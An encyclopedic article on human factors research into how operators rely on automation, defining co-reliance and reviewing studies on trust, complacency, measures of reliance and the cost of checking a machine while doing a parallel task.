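# Co-reliance between human operators and autonomous systems

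## What it means to rely on an automated system

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Much of it works alongside a person, who must keep deciding how much to leave to it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined this choice, which they call reliance, for decades. Co-reliance is a working name for an arrangement in which a person and an autonomous system each do part of a common task at the same time, and the result depends on both. The argument for this arrangement is that operators with a job of their own will leave more of the rest to the machine. Testing this requires some agreement on what counts as leaving work to the machine, but the usual measures can give opposite results for the same operator.

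In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied 28 volunteers in a flight simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each volunteer played an intelligence analyst, not a pilot, and had to classify ships along a coastline, where armed enemy ships were hiding among fishing boats and cargo ships. An automated pilot flew the aircraft along a preset search pattern, but the analyst could overrule it at any time by setting a different waypoint, the next place for the aircraft to fly to. The map showed a ring around each enemy ship to mark the range of its weapons, and the aircraft took damage inside the ring. A few volunteers wanted to choose the search pattern themselves and continually overrode the automated pilot. Others, flying with a more advanced version that was supposed to avoid the rings by itself, failed to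 step in when its calculations broke down and it flew them into weapons range without warning.

Reliance is a behavior. An operator relies on a machine for a function when they leave that function to it, without doing the work, checking it or overriding it. The analysts who kept setting waypoints relied on the automated pilot to fly the aircraft, but decided for themselves where it went. Those who did not intervene during the failure relied on it both to fly the aircraft and to decide where it went.

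### Trust is an attitude

Relying on an automated system is different from trusting it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they explain that beliefs about a machine, which come from experience, displays and even gossip, shape a person's attitude towards it. That attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, which the person acts on if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust,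 as Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), and others rely on one simply to save time.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley gave 17 military aviators four concurrent tasks in five-minute trials and let them hand any task to automation. Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also reported more trust in this system, but neither score predicted how long they left it on. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a log of what the operator did, although a study of 17 people could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. There were clearer patterns by task and workload. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to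 engage the automation when their workload was high.

Lee and See still give trust a large role, because few operators can fully understand a complex machine and trust makes up for what they don't understand. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust when it falls short. Good trust is also specific, meaning that it depends on what each function can do and changes with the situation. Most of the Georgia Tech participants showed this specificity in interviews, saying that in real life they would let the automated pilot handle general navigation but would hesitate to let it fly precisely near enemy ships.

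Lee and See name three bases for trust in a machine: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works), and its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile.

### Silence and alarms

If the simulator had an alarm that sounded whenever the aircraft came near a ring, an analyst who turned away at the sound would be complying with the alarm, and one who kept classifying ships because it was quiet would be relying on it. This distinction, from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), matters because the two responses should depend on different facts. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm means real danger, P(danger | alarm), and reliance on how often silence means safety, P(no danger | no alarm). An aid that never misses a threat but often raises false alarms therefore warrants a great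 deal of reliance and rather little compliance.

People do not keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students use a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some students had an aid that announced gauge failures. One version of the aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, so its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. The experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect. Students with this version still tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, even on trials where the aid was correctly silent, most likely because they kept checking the gauge.

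Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), found a similar asymmetry when 60 students searched blurred images for a target digit with the help of red "threat" and green "no threat" cues. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the students did not rely on the green ones, even though nine in ten of those were correct. Making the green cues less accurate did not affect compliance with the red ones. False alarms thus reduce both reliance and compliance.

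Much of the research on AI advice uses "reliance" to mean accepting a recommendation, which is closer to what Meyer calls compliance. Reliance in Meyer's sense, where the operator takes no action because the system is silent, matters more for operators who have their own screen to attend to, since the machine mostly runs without prompting them.

### Too much and too little

Over-reliance means relying on the machine where it does worse than the alternative, and under-reliance means failing to rely on it where it does better. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) used earlier terms, calling over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". (It also used "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effects on operators.) Lee and See give an example of each kind of error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did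 not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

Over-reliance is an act, but it does not require a wish to avoid work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe it as typically unintentional and caused by expectations that do not match the system.

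Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine when it is right or better, and not when it is wrong or worse. The amount of reliance does not show whether it is appropriate. Someone who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system will score well, as Raees and Papangelis observe, without showing any ability to tell good answers from bad. Someone who overrides every answer will catch every error but also spoil all the correct work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that any test of people working with AI score how well they catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

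### Four ways to measure it

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of time the automation is engaged. Ranes and colleagues used it in their study of aviators, and software can log it without interrupting the operator. It does not capture what the operator does while the automation is engaged.

Counting overrides gets a little closer. But an operator may leave a decision standing because they never looked at it, or because they looked hard and approved. To separate these cases a researcher has to record the looking. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, did so by putting the two halves of a job on separate displays. Their 41 participants kept a drifting circle centred with a joystick, and could switch away from that display to search four photographs for a human figure, while an aid announced "danger" or "safe". Since only one display was visible at a time, every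 check left a trace. Schuler and Yang could then calculate what they call blind reliance:

blind reliance = P(no threat reported and no check made | aid gives no alarm)

Blind compliance is the matching probability of reporting a threat without a check when the aid gives an alarm. Over 100 ten-second trials, average blind reliance rose from 0.44 in the first quarter to 0.65 in the last. By the end, 20 of the 41 participants relied blindly more than 90% of the time, up from 8, while 6 did so less than 10% of the time. Most had settled into a habit, so a moderate group average may not describe any individual operator.

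The remaining measure, common in research on AI advice, is agreement: how often the person's final answer matches the machine's. Its weakness is that people often agree with a machine because they would have given the same answer anyway. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore work in sequence, with the person answering alone first and again after seeing the advice. Wiczorek and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by running some blocks of trials with no cues at all. They estimated a threshold, *c*, for how much evidence a student needed before declaring a threat, and measured how far each cue moved it:

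compliance = *c*(no cue available) − *c*("threat" cue)

reliance = *c*("no threat" cue) − *c*(no cue available)

A score of zero means that the cue left the student's threshold where it was.

A hypothetical hour in the Georgia Tech simulator shows how far these measures can diverge. The automated pilot flies the whole hour and proposes 40 waypoints, 36 of which match a route the analyst marked in advance. Of the four that differ, the analyst accepts two and overrides two. Before 38 of the 40 waypoints, including all four that differ, the analyst stops classifying ships and checks the map for rings.

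| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time automation is engaged | 60 of 60 minutes | 100% |
| Waypoints not overridden | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Machine's choice accepted after initial disagreement | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Waypoints neither overridden nor checked | 2 of 40 | 5% |

This analyst scores 100% on the top line, the highest possible reliance. The participants who resisted the search pattern throughout would also score 100%, because the automated pilot still flew the aircraft to the waypoints they set. On the bottom line, the analyst scores below 10%, which Schuler and Yang call "extreme disuse". If each check takes fifteen seconds, the checks take up nine and a half minutes of the hour, leaving less time for the ships.

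### Why designers want more reliance

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, but because a failure would have cost so much, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth. The caution was understandable, but it kept people busy with work the rovers could have done.

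Organisations often adopt automated systems to save labour. Salaries are the largest cost of running systems of people and machines, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, and the US Navy founded a programme on the belief that more autonomous machines would let it sail large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues think this is shortsighted, since a machine that performs well alone may still work poorly in a team. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that an automated pilot could reduce the crew needed for surveillance flights.

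Under-reliance can also make the result worse. In the digit search, Wiczorek and colleagues calculated how well a student would have done by following the cues and ignoring the images. They measured this with *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone tells signals from non-signals. Following the more accurate cues alone would have given a *d′* of 3.03, but students who saw both the cues and the images reached 2.39 at best. With the less accurate cues, the figures were 1.93 and 1.64. Students did worse than the cues alone in every condition, mainly because they gave the cues too little weight.

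People rely too little on automated systems for several reasons. Parasuraman and Riley mainly blame false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Ibrahim and colleagues add overconfidence in one's own ability and "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use an automated system, which can develop after seeing it make mistakes.

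The Army study shows why using automation more does not necessarily reduce workload. Each 10% increase in the time aviators kept the automation engaged was associated with 1.06 more points on the task score. The aviators chose when to engage it, so this is weaker evidence of cause than random assignment would give. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, and their ratings of their own workload did not fall as they used it more. Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it worked. If so, they resembled the invented analyst, who fully engaged the machine but still gave it much of their attention. A designer who wants to free that attention has to reduce the checking, not just keep the automation on for longer. But less checking would not have helped the analysts whose automated pilot flew them into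 weapons range, because checking was their only protection against a failure that triggered no alarm.

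## What co-reliance is and what it is not

Co-reliance has no standard definition in human factors, but the working definition has three conditions. The operator and the machine work towards a common result, they work at the same time, and each depends on the other, so good work by either can be wasted if the other fails. Giving operators work of their own can reduce how much they check the machine, and in co-reliance that work is part of the job the machine is doing.

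The operator's part of such a job is a parallel task, which is work done while the machine is running that contributes to the shared result. A secondary task also occupies the operator but does not contribute to that result. For example, an analyst who classifies ships while an automated pilot flies the aircraft has a parallel task. Doing crossword puzzles during the flight would be a secondary task.

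### Other ways to divide the work

Aboard a surveillance aircraft, co-reliance and the arrangements closest to it might look like this:

| Arrangement | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Supervisory control | The machine flies and classifies ships. The analyst watches and steps in if something goes wrong. |
| Shared control | The analyst and the machine steer at the same time, through the same stick. |
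| Traded control | The machine flies over open water, and the analyst takes over near enemy ships. |
| Delegation | The analyst assigns the machine a stretch of coast to search. |
| Redundancy | The analyst and the machine each classify every ship and compare their answers. |
| Co-reliance | The machine flies while the analyst classifies ships. |

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank proposed supervisory control for machines that could not yet do a whole job by themselves. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that people allocate tasks to one or more machines and then monitor them. A supervisor's work is mostly watching, so watching closely does not take time from other work, whereas an operator with a parallel task gets less of their own work done whenever they stop to watch the machine.

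Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it. As quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a person and a computer share control when they work "on the same task at the same time" and trade it when they work on the same task at different times. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the example of airline pilots, who usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. During the climb, however, they may handle lateral navigation while the automation handles vertical navigation. A flight in which pilots and automation trade control between phases can therefore include a phase of co-reliance.

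In co-reliance, as in shared control, the person and the machine work at the same time, but in co-reliance they do different work. Under the strict definition that de Winter and colleagues cite, shared control means acting together on a task that either party could, in the right conditions, do alone. Warning systems do not qualify, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. Co-reliance and shared control also differ in purpose. In haptic shared control, the driver feels the machine's steering as a force on the wheel. Its supporters want to keep the driver involved enough to catch the machine's errors, whereas a designer who gives the operator a parallel task hopes the operator will leave the machine alone.

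Inagaki uses "sharing" more broadly, to cover three types. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do, as power steering does for a driver. In relief, the machine lightens the person's load. In partitioning, the person and the machine take complementary parts of one function, as when a driver steers and a computer controls the speed. Partitioning is the closest of the three to co-reliance, but co-reliance can also combine different jobs, such as flying and classifying ships.

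Delegation assigns work without specifying what the person does afterwards. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, describes it as something team members negotiate, particularly when one of them cannot complete a task and needs a backup. The analyst who assigns a stretch of coast to the machine might then watch it, search another stretch or take a break. Delegation leads to co-reliance only if the person keeps part of the job and works on it while the machine does the rest.

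With redundancy, both parties do the whole task, so one can fail without spoiling the result. Co-reliance lacks this protection because each party does a part of the task that the other does not.

### Types of interdependence

Johnson and colleagues argue that designers have paid too much attention to how independent a machine is, and too little to how people and machines depend on each other. They separate hard constraints, which determine whether an activity is possible, from soft interdependence, which covers help that a party could manage without, such as a teammate mentioning that it has started to rain. They observe that support for this kind of help distinguishes great teams from good ones.

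*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) distinguishes required from opportunistic interdependence. Required interdependence arises when a party lacks the knowledge, skills or resources to do something alone. For example, a drone that can explore a disaster site but cannot carry victims needs someone who can carry them. Opportunistic interdependence arises when the parties could work separately but see a chance to do better together. Co-reliance can be of either kind. An analyst who cannot fly needs the automated pilot, while a trained pilot might use it to have more time for the ships.

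Verhagen and colleagues also describe four types of interdependence based on how the tasks fit together:

- **Pooled:** the parties do their tasks independently, without interacting.
- **Sequential:** one party has to wait for another to finish.
- **Reciprocal:** the parties take turns at completing parts of a task.
- **Team:** the parties do their own tasks at the same time and may also act jointly, for example by carrying a victim together.

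The need for coordination increases from pooled to sequential, reciprocal and team interdependence. Co-reliance mostly falls under team interdependence, although it does not require joint action. Sequential and reciprocal work do not qualify because the parties do not work at the same time. Pooled work qualifies only if one party's failure spoils what the other has achieved.

A later experiment by Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, reported in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, used different categories. People played a search-and-rescue game with a virtual robot called RescueBot. In the "complete independence" version, the person and the robot could each remove every obstacle and rescue every victim. In the "optional interdependence" version they could also act jointly, which was four times faster, and in the "required interdependence" version they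 had to do everything jointly. In the "complementary independence" version, only the robot could remove obstacles and only the person could rescue victims. Despite its name, this last version fits the definition of co-reliance, because the person can't rescue a victim behind a boulder until the robot removes it, and the robot needs the person to complete the rescue.

Two parties designed to depend on each other may not do so in practice. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether they do, using STRIPS, a notation that lists the conditions each action needs and the effects it has. One party depends on the other when its action needs a condition that the other's action created. The researchers paired trained AI agents with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found that teams' scores did not necessarily reflect how well they cooperated. A high score is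 therefore poor evidence of co-reliance, since one party may have done nearly all the cooking.

### Borderline cases

A lane-keeping system detects the lane markings and applies a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. This is shared control, because the driver and the system are doing the same job through the same wheel. The classification is less obvious when the driver steers and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, handles the speed. By Inagaki's account this would be partitioning, and it meets the conditions for co-reliance. De Winter and colleagues classify adaptive cruise control as traded control, since the driver and the system take turns controlling the speed. Both descriptions are correct, because the two divide the driving between them whenever the system has control of the speed.

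The classification thus depends on where the task begins and ends. Johnson and colleagues note the same problem with autonomy, since almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Anyone who describes an arrangement as co-reliance needs to specify the task.

A car with conditional automation, known as Level 3, can steer, control its speed and monitor its surroundings. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, a driver who trusts this automation will probably rely on it by keeping it on and monitoring the driving less. A driver who reads email in such a car may therefore be relying on it a great deal, but this is not co-reliance, because the email is a secondary task that does nothing to get the car to its destination. It would be co-reliance if a courier sorted parcels for the next stop while the van drove itself, because the customer needs both the driving and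 the sorting, and a mistake in either can delay the delivery.

Suppose a human pilot searches the northern half of an area for boats while an autonomous aircraft searches the southern half. If the aim is to find as many boats as possible, this is only pooled work, because their finds add up and a poor search in the south does not affect the boats found in the north. If the aim is to declare the whole area clear, this is co-reliance, because a missed boat in either half makes the declaration false. The pilot's careful search is then worth little without an equally careful search in the south. If both had searched the whole area, the arrangement would have been redundancy.

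The analyst aboard a self-flying aircraft is close to a textbook case of co-reliance. In the Georgia Tech simulator, the analyst could classify a ship only once the aircraft had come close enough for its cameras, and the flight was of little use unless the analyst identified the ships. But the analyst also supervised some of the flying. In the basic mode, according to Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, the analyst was responsible for keeping the aircraft out of weapons range.

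Agbeyibor and colleagues classify the mission as "unitary" and "disjunctive", terms from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's taxonomy of group tasks. A unitary task cannot be split into subtasks, and a disjunctive one requires the group to settle on a single member's solution. The terms fit the choice of route well, because the aircraft can follow only one, but they fit the mission as a whole less well, because it requires both flying and identifying ships, which are separate jobs.

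Finally, some operators could finish the job alone if the machine failed. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) distinguishes "forced dependency" teams from teams whose members could each technically complete the task. Members of a forced dependency team have to interact, typically because one person cannot carry out every action or because one side has information that the other lacks. Either kind of team can be co-reliant if the result depends on both parties under the division of work they actually use. But being able to take over weakens the dependence, because an operator who can quickly redo the machine's work loses only a little time when it fails.

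At the other extreme, some operators cannot take over from the machine at all. De Winter and colleagues point out that some military aircraft are too unstable to fly without rapid corrections from a computer. The pilot and the computer work at the same time on different tasks, and the flight depends on both, so this counts as co-reliance. But giving the pilot another task would not make them rely more on the computer for corrections, because it already makes all of them. A parallel task can increase reliance only where the operator could otherwise do the machine's part, check it or override it.

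### The argument for a parallel task

The argument that a parallel task increases reliance has three premises:

1. Checking becomes more expensive. Operators with their own work have to interrupt it or slow down to check the machine.
2. Responsibility feels shared. Operators who are in charge of one part of a job feel less need to watch over the rest.
3. Mutual dependence builds trust. Operators who need the machine, and whose work the machine needs in turn, come to expect that it will do its part.

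The argument does not need all three. Any one of them could increase reliance, provided that nothing offsets it.

The premise about checking does not require teamwork, because any task can leave a person too busy to check a machine. It assumes that operators care about their own task. If they think the machine's part matters more, they may neglect their own work to keep watching the machine. The premise also depends on the layout of the workplace. In the Georgia Tech simulator, the weapons rings were on the same map as the ships, so an analyst looking for ships could notice a ring without making a separate check. A parallel task like this might even make checking easier.

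Responsibility is harder to define. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an operator is accountable to others for, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual influence on the outcome. The two do not always match, since an organisation can hold someone accountable for a system they have little influence over. The second premise is about how responsible the operator feels, which may differ from both. An operator who does only part of the work may still feel responsible for more than that part. Inagaki warns that if designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, operators may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a function. Operators who believe they are accountable for the whole result have good reason to keep checking the automation.

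Feeling less responsible is also different from relying more, and an experiment has to measure both to show that one leads to the other. *Whose Job Is It Anyway* examined both in a sorting and assembly task that people shared with a co-worker. The co-worker was a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot, and ranked as a subordinate, peer or supervisor.

The premise about trust has some support in theory. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, suggest that under the right conditions, people who are highly interdependent with a machine can come to treat it as a teammate instead of a tool. As a counterexample, they describe a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot with their life but would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as a wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, whereas depending on the drone means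 giving up control and believing that it will help when needed.

Verhagen and colleagues found in their 2022 experiment that high interdependence reduced both trust and reliance. Other researchers claim only that interdependence helps people judge how trustworthy a machine is. If the machine is unreliable, a more accurate judgement would mean less trust.

The premises can also have opposing effects. The more an operator's own work depends on the machine, the more they stand to lose if it fails unnoticed. A parallel task may therefore make each check more burdensome but also more worthwhile, and it is unclear from the argument which effect is larger.

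### What an experiment can show

Whether a task is parallel or secondary determines which premises an experiment can test. In *The Effects of Automation Reliability and Multi-tasking on Trust and Reliance*, Guznov, Nelson and colleagues (2015) had participants search for insurgents in a simulated unmanned system with an automated aid of varying reliability, and also studied the effect of multitasking. If the extra work in such an experiment does not count towards the search, the results can show whether people rely on the aid more when they are busy, but not whether they rely on it more when they and the aid are contributing to the same result.

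Testing that would take at least three groups: one with no task besides monitoring the machine, one with a secondary task and one with a parallel task. If *R* is the average reliance in a group, two comparisons separate the effects:

effect of being busy = *R*(secondary task) − *R*(no task)

effect of contributing to the result = *R*(parallel task) − *R*(secondary task)

In the surveillance simulator, the first group would only monitor the automated pilot. The second would classify ships in recordings from another coast, and the third would classify the ships around their own aircraft. The two classification tasks would need to be equally difficult and pay the same, or differences in effort or pay could affect the comparison between the second and third groups. The researchers would also need to show the aircraft's position and the weapons rings on a separate screen. Otherwise, the third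 group could monitor the aircraft just by classifying ships.

Even this design could not separate the effect of shared responsibility from that of mutual dependence, because a parallel task may change both. To isolate responsibility, researchers could give all participants the same parallel task and the same automated pilot, but tell only half of them that they will have to answer for any damage to the aircraft. The Georgia Tech modes do not provide this comparison, because in the mode where the analyst and the automated pilot shared responsibility for avoiding enemy weapons, the automated pilot had also gained the ability to avoid them by itself. An analyst who checked less in that mode might have felt less responsible, or might have noticed that the automated pilot was more capable.

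## How a second task raises the cost of checking the machine

The first premise of the argument for co-reliance is that operators with a second task check the machine less, because each check takes attention away from that task. This assumes that operators weigh, at least roughly, how much a check might help against the attention it takes.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose the machine makes an error on a share *p* of its steps, an unnoticed error loses *L* points, and a check catches an error with probability *d*. A check is then worth *p* × *L* × *d* points on average. It costs the operator some effort, *e*, plus the value of the parallel work they could have done in that time, *w*. Checking pays when

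*p* × *L* × *d* > *e* + *w*

so the error rate above which it pays is

*p*\* = (*e* + *w*) / (*L* × *d*)

Suppose each machine error loses 20 points, and an operator's checks catch 80% of errors and take 0.2 points of effort each. If the operator has no other work (*w* = 0), checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.2 / (0.8 × 20), or 1.25%. If each check also means forgoing 1 point of parallel work (*w* = 1), the threshold rises to 1.2 / 16, or 7.5%.

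| Machine's error rate | Average value of a check | Net gain, no other work | Net gain, parallel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | −0.04 | −1.04 |
| 5% | 0.80 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 1.60 | +1.40 | +0.40 |

By this calculation, the parallel task changes the decision only when the machine's error rate is between 1.25% and 7.5%. Below that range neither operator should check the machine, and above it both should.

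At an error rate of 5%, the machine makes about five errors in 100 steps. An operator with no other work should check every step. They would catch four of the errors, lose 20 points to the fifth and lose another 20 to the effort of checking, finishing on −40. An operator with a parallel task who never checks loses 100 points to errors but earns 100 from their own work, and breaks even. If they checked every step, they would also finish on −40. The busy operator therefore does better by not checking, even though five times as many errors go through. This holds only if 20 points is the right penalty for an error. If an error really does 50 points of damage, the error rate above which the busy operator should check falls to 3%, so they should check every step after all.

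A parallel task may also make the checks less effective. If a hurried glance catches only 40% of errors, the busy operator's threshold for checking doubles to 15%. The operator then has less reason to check, because checking catches fewer errors and also takes attention from the other task.

In practice the error rate varies from one step to the next, and an operator who is short of time does best to check the steps where errors are likely. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes how a machine could make this choice for the operator. The machine sorts a batch of objects into two classes and refers some of them to a person, who makes the final decision on those and whose accuracy falls as the number of referrals grows. For each object, the machine compares the expected cost of deciding by itself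 with the expected cost of referring it. The cost of referring is a fixed amount plus the expected cost of the person's mistakes. The machine then refers the objects for which referral reduces the expected cost most.

In one numerical example from Kaza and colleagues, a false alarm loses 8 points, a miss loses 12 and a referral loses 0.5. When the machine estimates a 5% chance of a target, dismissing the object loses 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points on average, so referring it to a person could save at most 0.1. When the machine estimates a 40% chance, either answer loses 4.8 points on average, and a referral could save up to 4.3. Kaza and colleagues tested the method with people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen under time pressure. It did significantly better than a policy that chose referrals without using the data on each object.

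Operators in co-reliance usually have to decide for themselves when to check the machine, without knowing its confidence level. Some can still make a good guess about when a check is needed. An analyst on a surveillance flight, for example, might ignore the route over open water and check it only near enemy ships.

### What busy operators miss

The best-known evidence that other work reduces checking comes from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people over four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and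 high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using the constant-reliability system were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those using the variable one. But when watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and the automation caught either 14 of them (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). When it caught one, a red light came on and it fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved. Participants who did nothing were therefore relying on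 the automation in Meyer's sense. After the fourth block, participants whose automation changed in reliability were catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch few. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

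Aviation researchers call this complacency, a lapse in vigilance that comes from assuming without good reason that all is well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The flight simulation is fairly close to co-reliance because tracking, managing fuel and monitoring gauges are all parts of flying one aircraft, although the experimenters scored them separately.

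The results support the premise that competing work reduces checking, but they do not fit the arithmetic above very well. Among participants whose automation had constant reliability, those whose system missed seven of 16 malfunctions caught no larger a share of the missed ones than those whose system missed two. Operators who weighed the benefits of checking against the effect on their other work would probably have watched the less reliable system more closely. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more malfunctions without doing worse at tracking or fuel management. If every look at the gauges had taken away from those tasks, their scores on them should have been lower.

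Parasuraman and colleagues explain the 1992 result with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it too early and stop examining it. Steady automation encourages this, unlike automation that keeps changing. The researchers' instructions may also have contributed. They told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. Giving an operator a parallel task similarly suggests where to look, so some of the drop in checking might come from the assignment itself rather than the workload.

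The experiment mentioned earlier, in which people searched for insurgents using a simulated ground robot, directly compared the same people doing one task and doing two. Forty-eight participants watched the robot's video and accepted or rejected an aid's classification of each combatant. In one phase they did only this, and in the other they also listened for radio commands to their call sign and pressed the matching coloured, numbered button. The aid was 55%, 75% or 93% reliable, depending on the group.

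With the least reliable aid, participants accepted an average of 7.4 classifications when they were only searching and 8.5 when they also had the radio. The radio did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the aid or how reliable they thought it was. The first premise implies this pattern, because an operator who is too busy to check a machine will rely on it more without thinking any better of it.

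The effect was small, however, at about one extra acceptance per person, and the researchers reported no such difference for the two better aids. The published statistics for reliance also correspond to 36 participants, not 48. It is unclear whether the extra acceptances did any harm, since search performance did not fall significantly. Because the radio was only a secondary task, a parallel task might have a different effect.

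Participants misjudged the reliability of the three aids, estimating it on average at 60%, 64% and 84% when the true figures were 55%, 75% and 93%. These misjudgments matter because people decide whether to check a machine based on the error rate they believe it has. In the hypothetical example, a busy operator should not check a machine that errs 7% of the time, but one who believes it errs 16% of the time will check it. Keeping operators busy does not correct that belief, and an operator who seldom looks at the machine will learn little about its reliability.

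The effect of extra work may also wear off with practice. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people handled tracking, fuel and gauges together, and the researchers sometimes automated one of the three. Automating the tracking made people more accurate at watching the gauges, which suggests that tracking had been taking attention they needed. But the benefit faded over four rounds as people got better at doing all three tasks together. A parallel task that fully occupies a new operator may likewise leave an experienced one with attention to spare, and they may go back to checking the machine.

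### Trust and confidence in oneself

An operator who can take over from the machine also has to consider whether they would do the job better. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing a task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. Someone who half-trusts a machine may therefore use it for a job they are bad at but refuse it for one they are good at.

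Two years earlier, in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Moray, Lee (1992) had studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could operate its three controllers by hand or leave them on automatic, and they rated their trust and self-confidence throughout. A fault affected their trust over several trials. A statistical model that followed trust and self-confidence over time, and allowed for each operator's individual bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the automatic controllers. The individual biases, which matched people's general attitudes to automation, account for some of that variance, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less than these figures. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

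A parallel task could affect either side of this comparison, especially if it resembles the machine's work. In the earlier example, a pilot searches the northern half of an area for boats while an autonomous aircraft searches the southern half. A pilot who finds many boats may become more confident and want to search the south too, while one who struggles may be glad to leave it to the machine. The pilot also learns what makes boats hard to spot, and might then forgive the machine's misses or, just as easily, notice mistakes that someone without this experience would overlook. An analyst who classifies ships learns much less about flying, so the task should have less effect on whether they think they could fly the route better than the machine.

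*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where doing similar work seems to have raised trust in the machine. Participants and an autonomous program took turns using a robotic arm to stack ten blocks into a pyramid. If the pyramid collapsed, participants lost everything they had earned in that session. They could take control before each of the robot's turns, but doing so forfeited the reward for that step. Participants watched the arm directly in the easiest of three sessions, only through cameras in the next, and through upside-down camera images in the hardest.

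Participants reported more trust in the robot after the hardest session than after the easiest (*p* = 0.049, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05). They rated its competence at 5.1 out of 7 before they started and 6.1 after the hardest session. The dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, measured trust without a questionnaire and showed the same difference. Neither measure counts how often people took control from the robot, so the results concern trust more than reliance.

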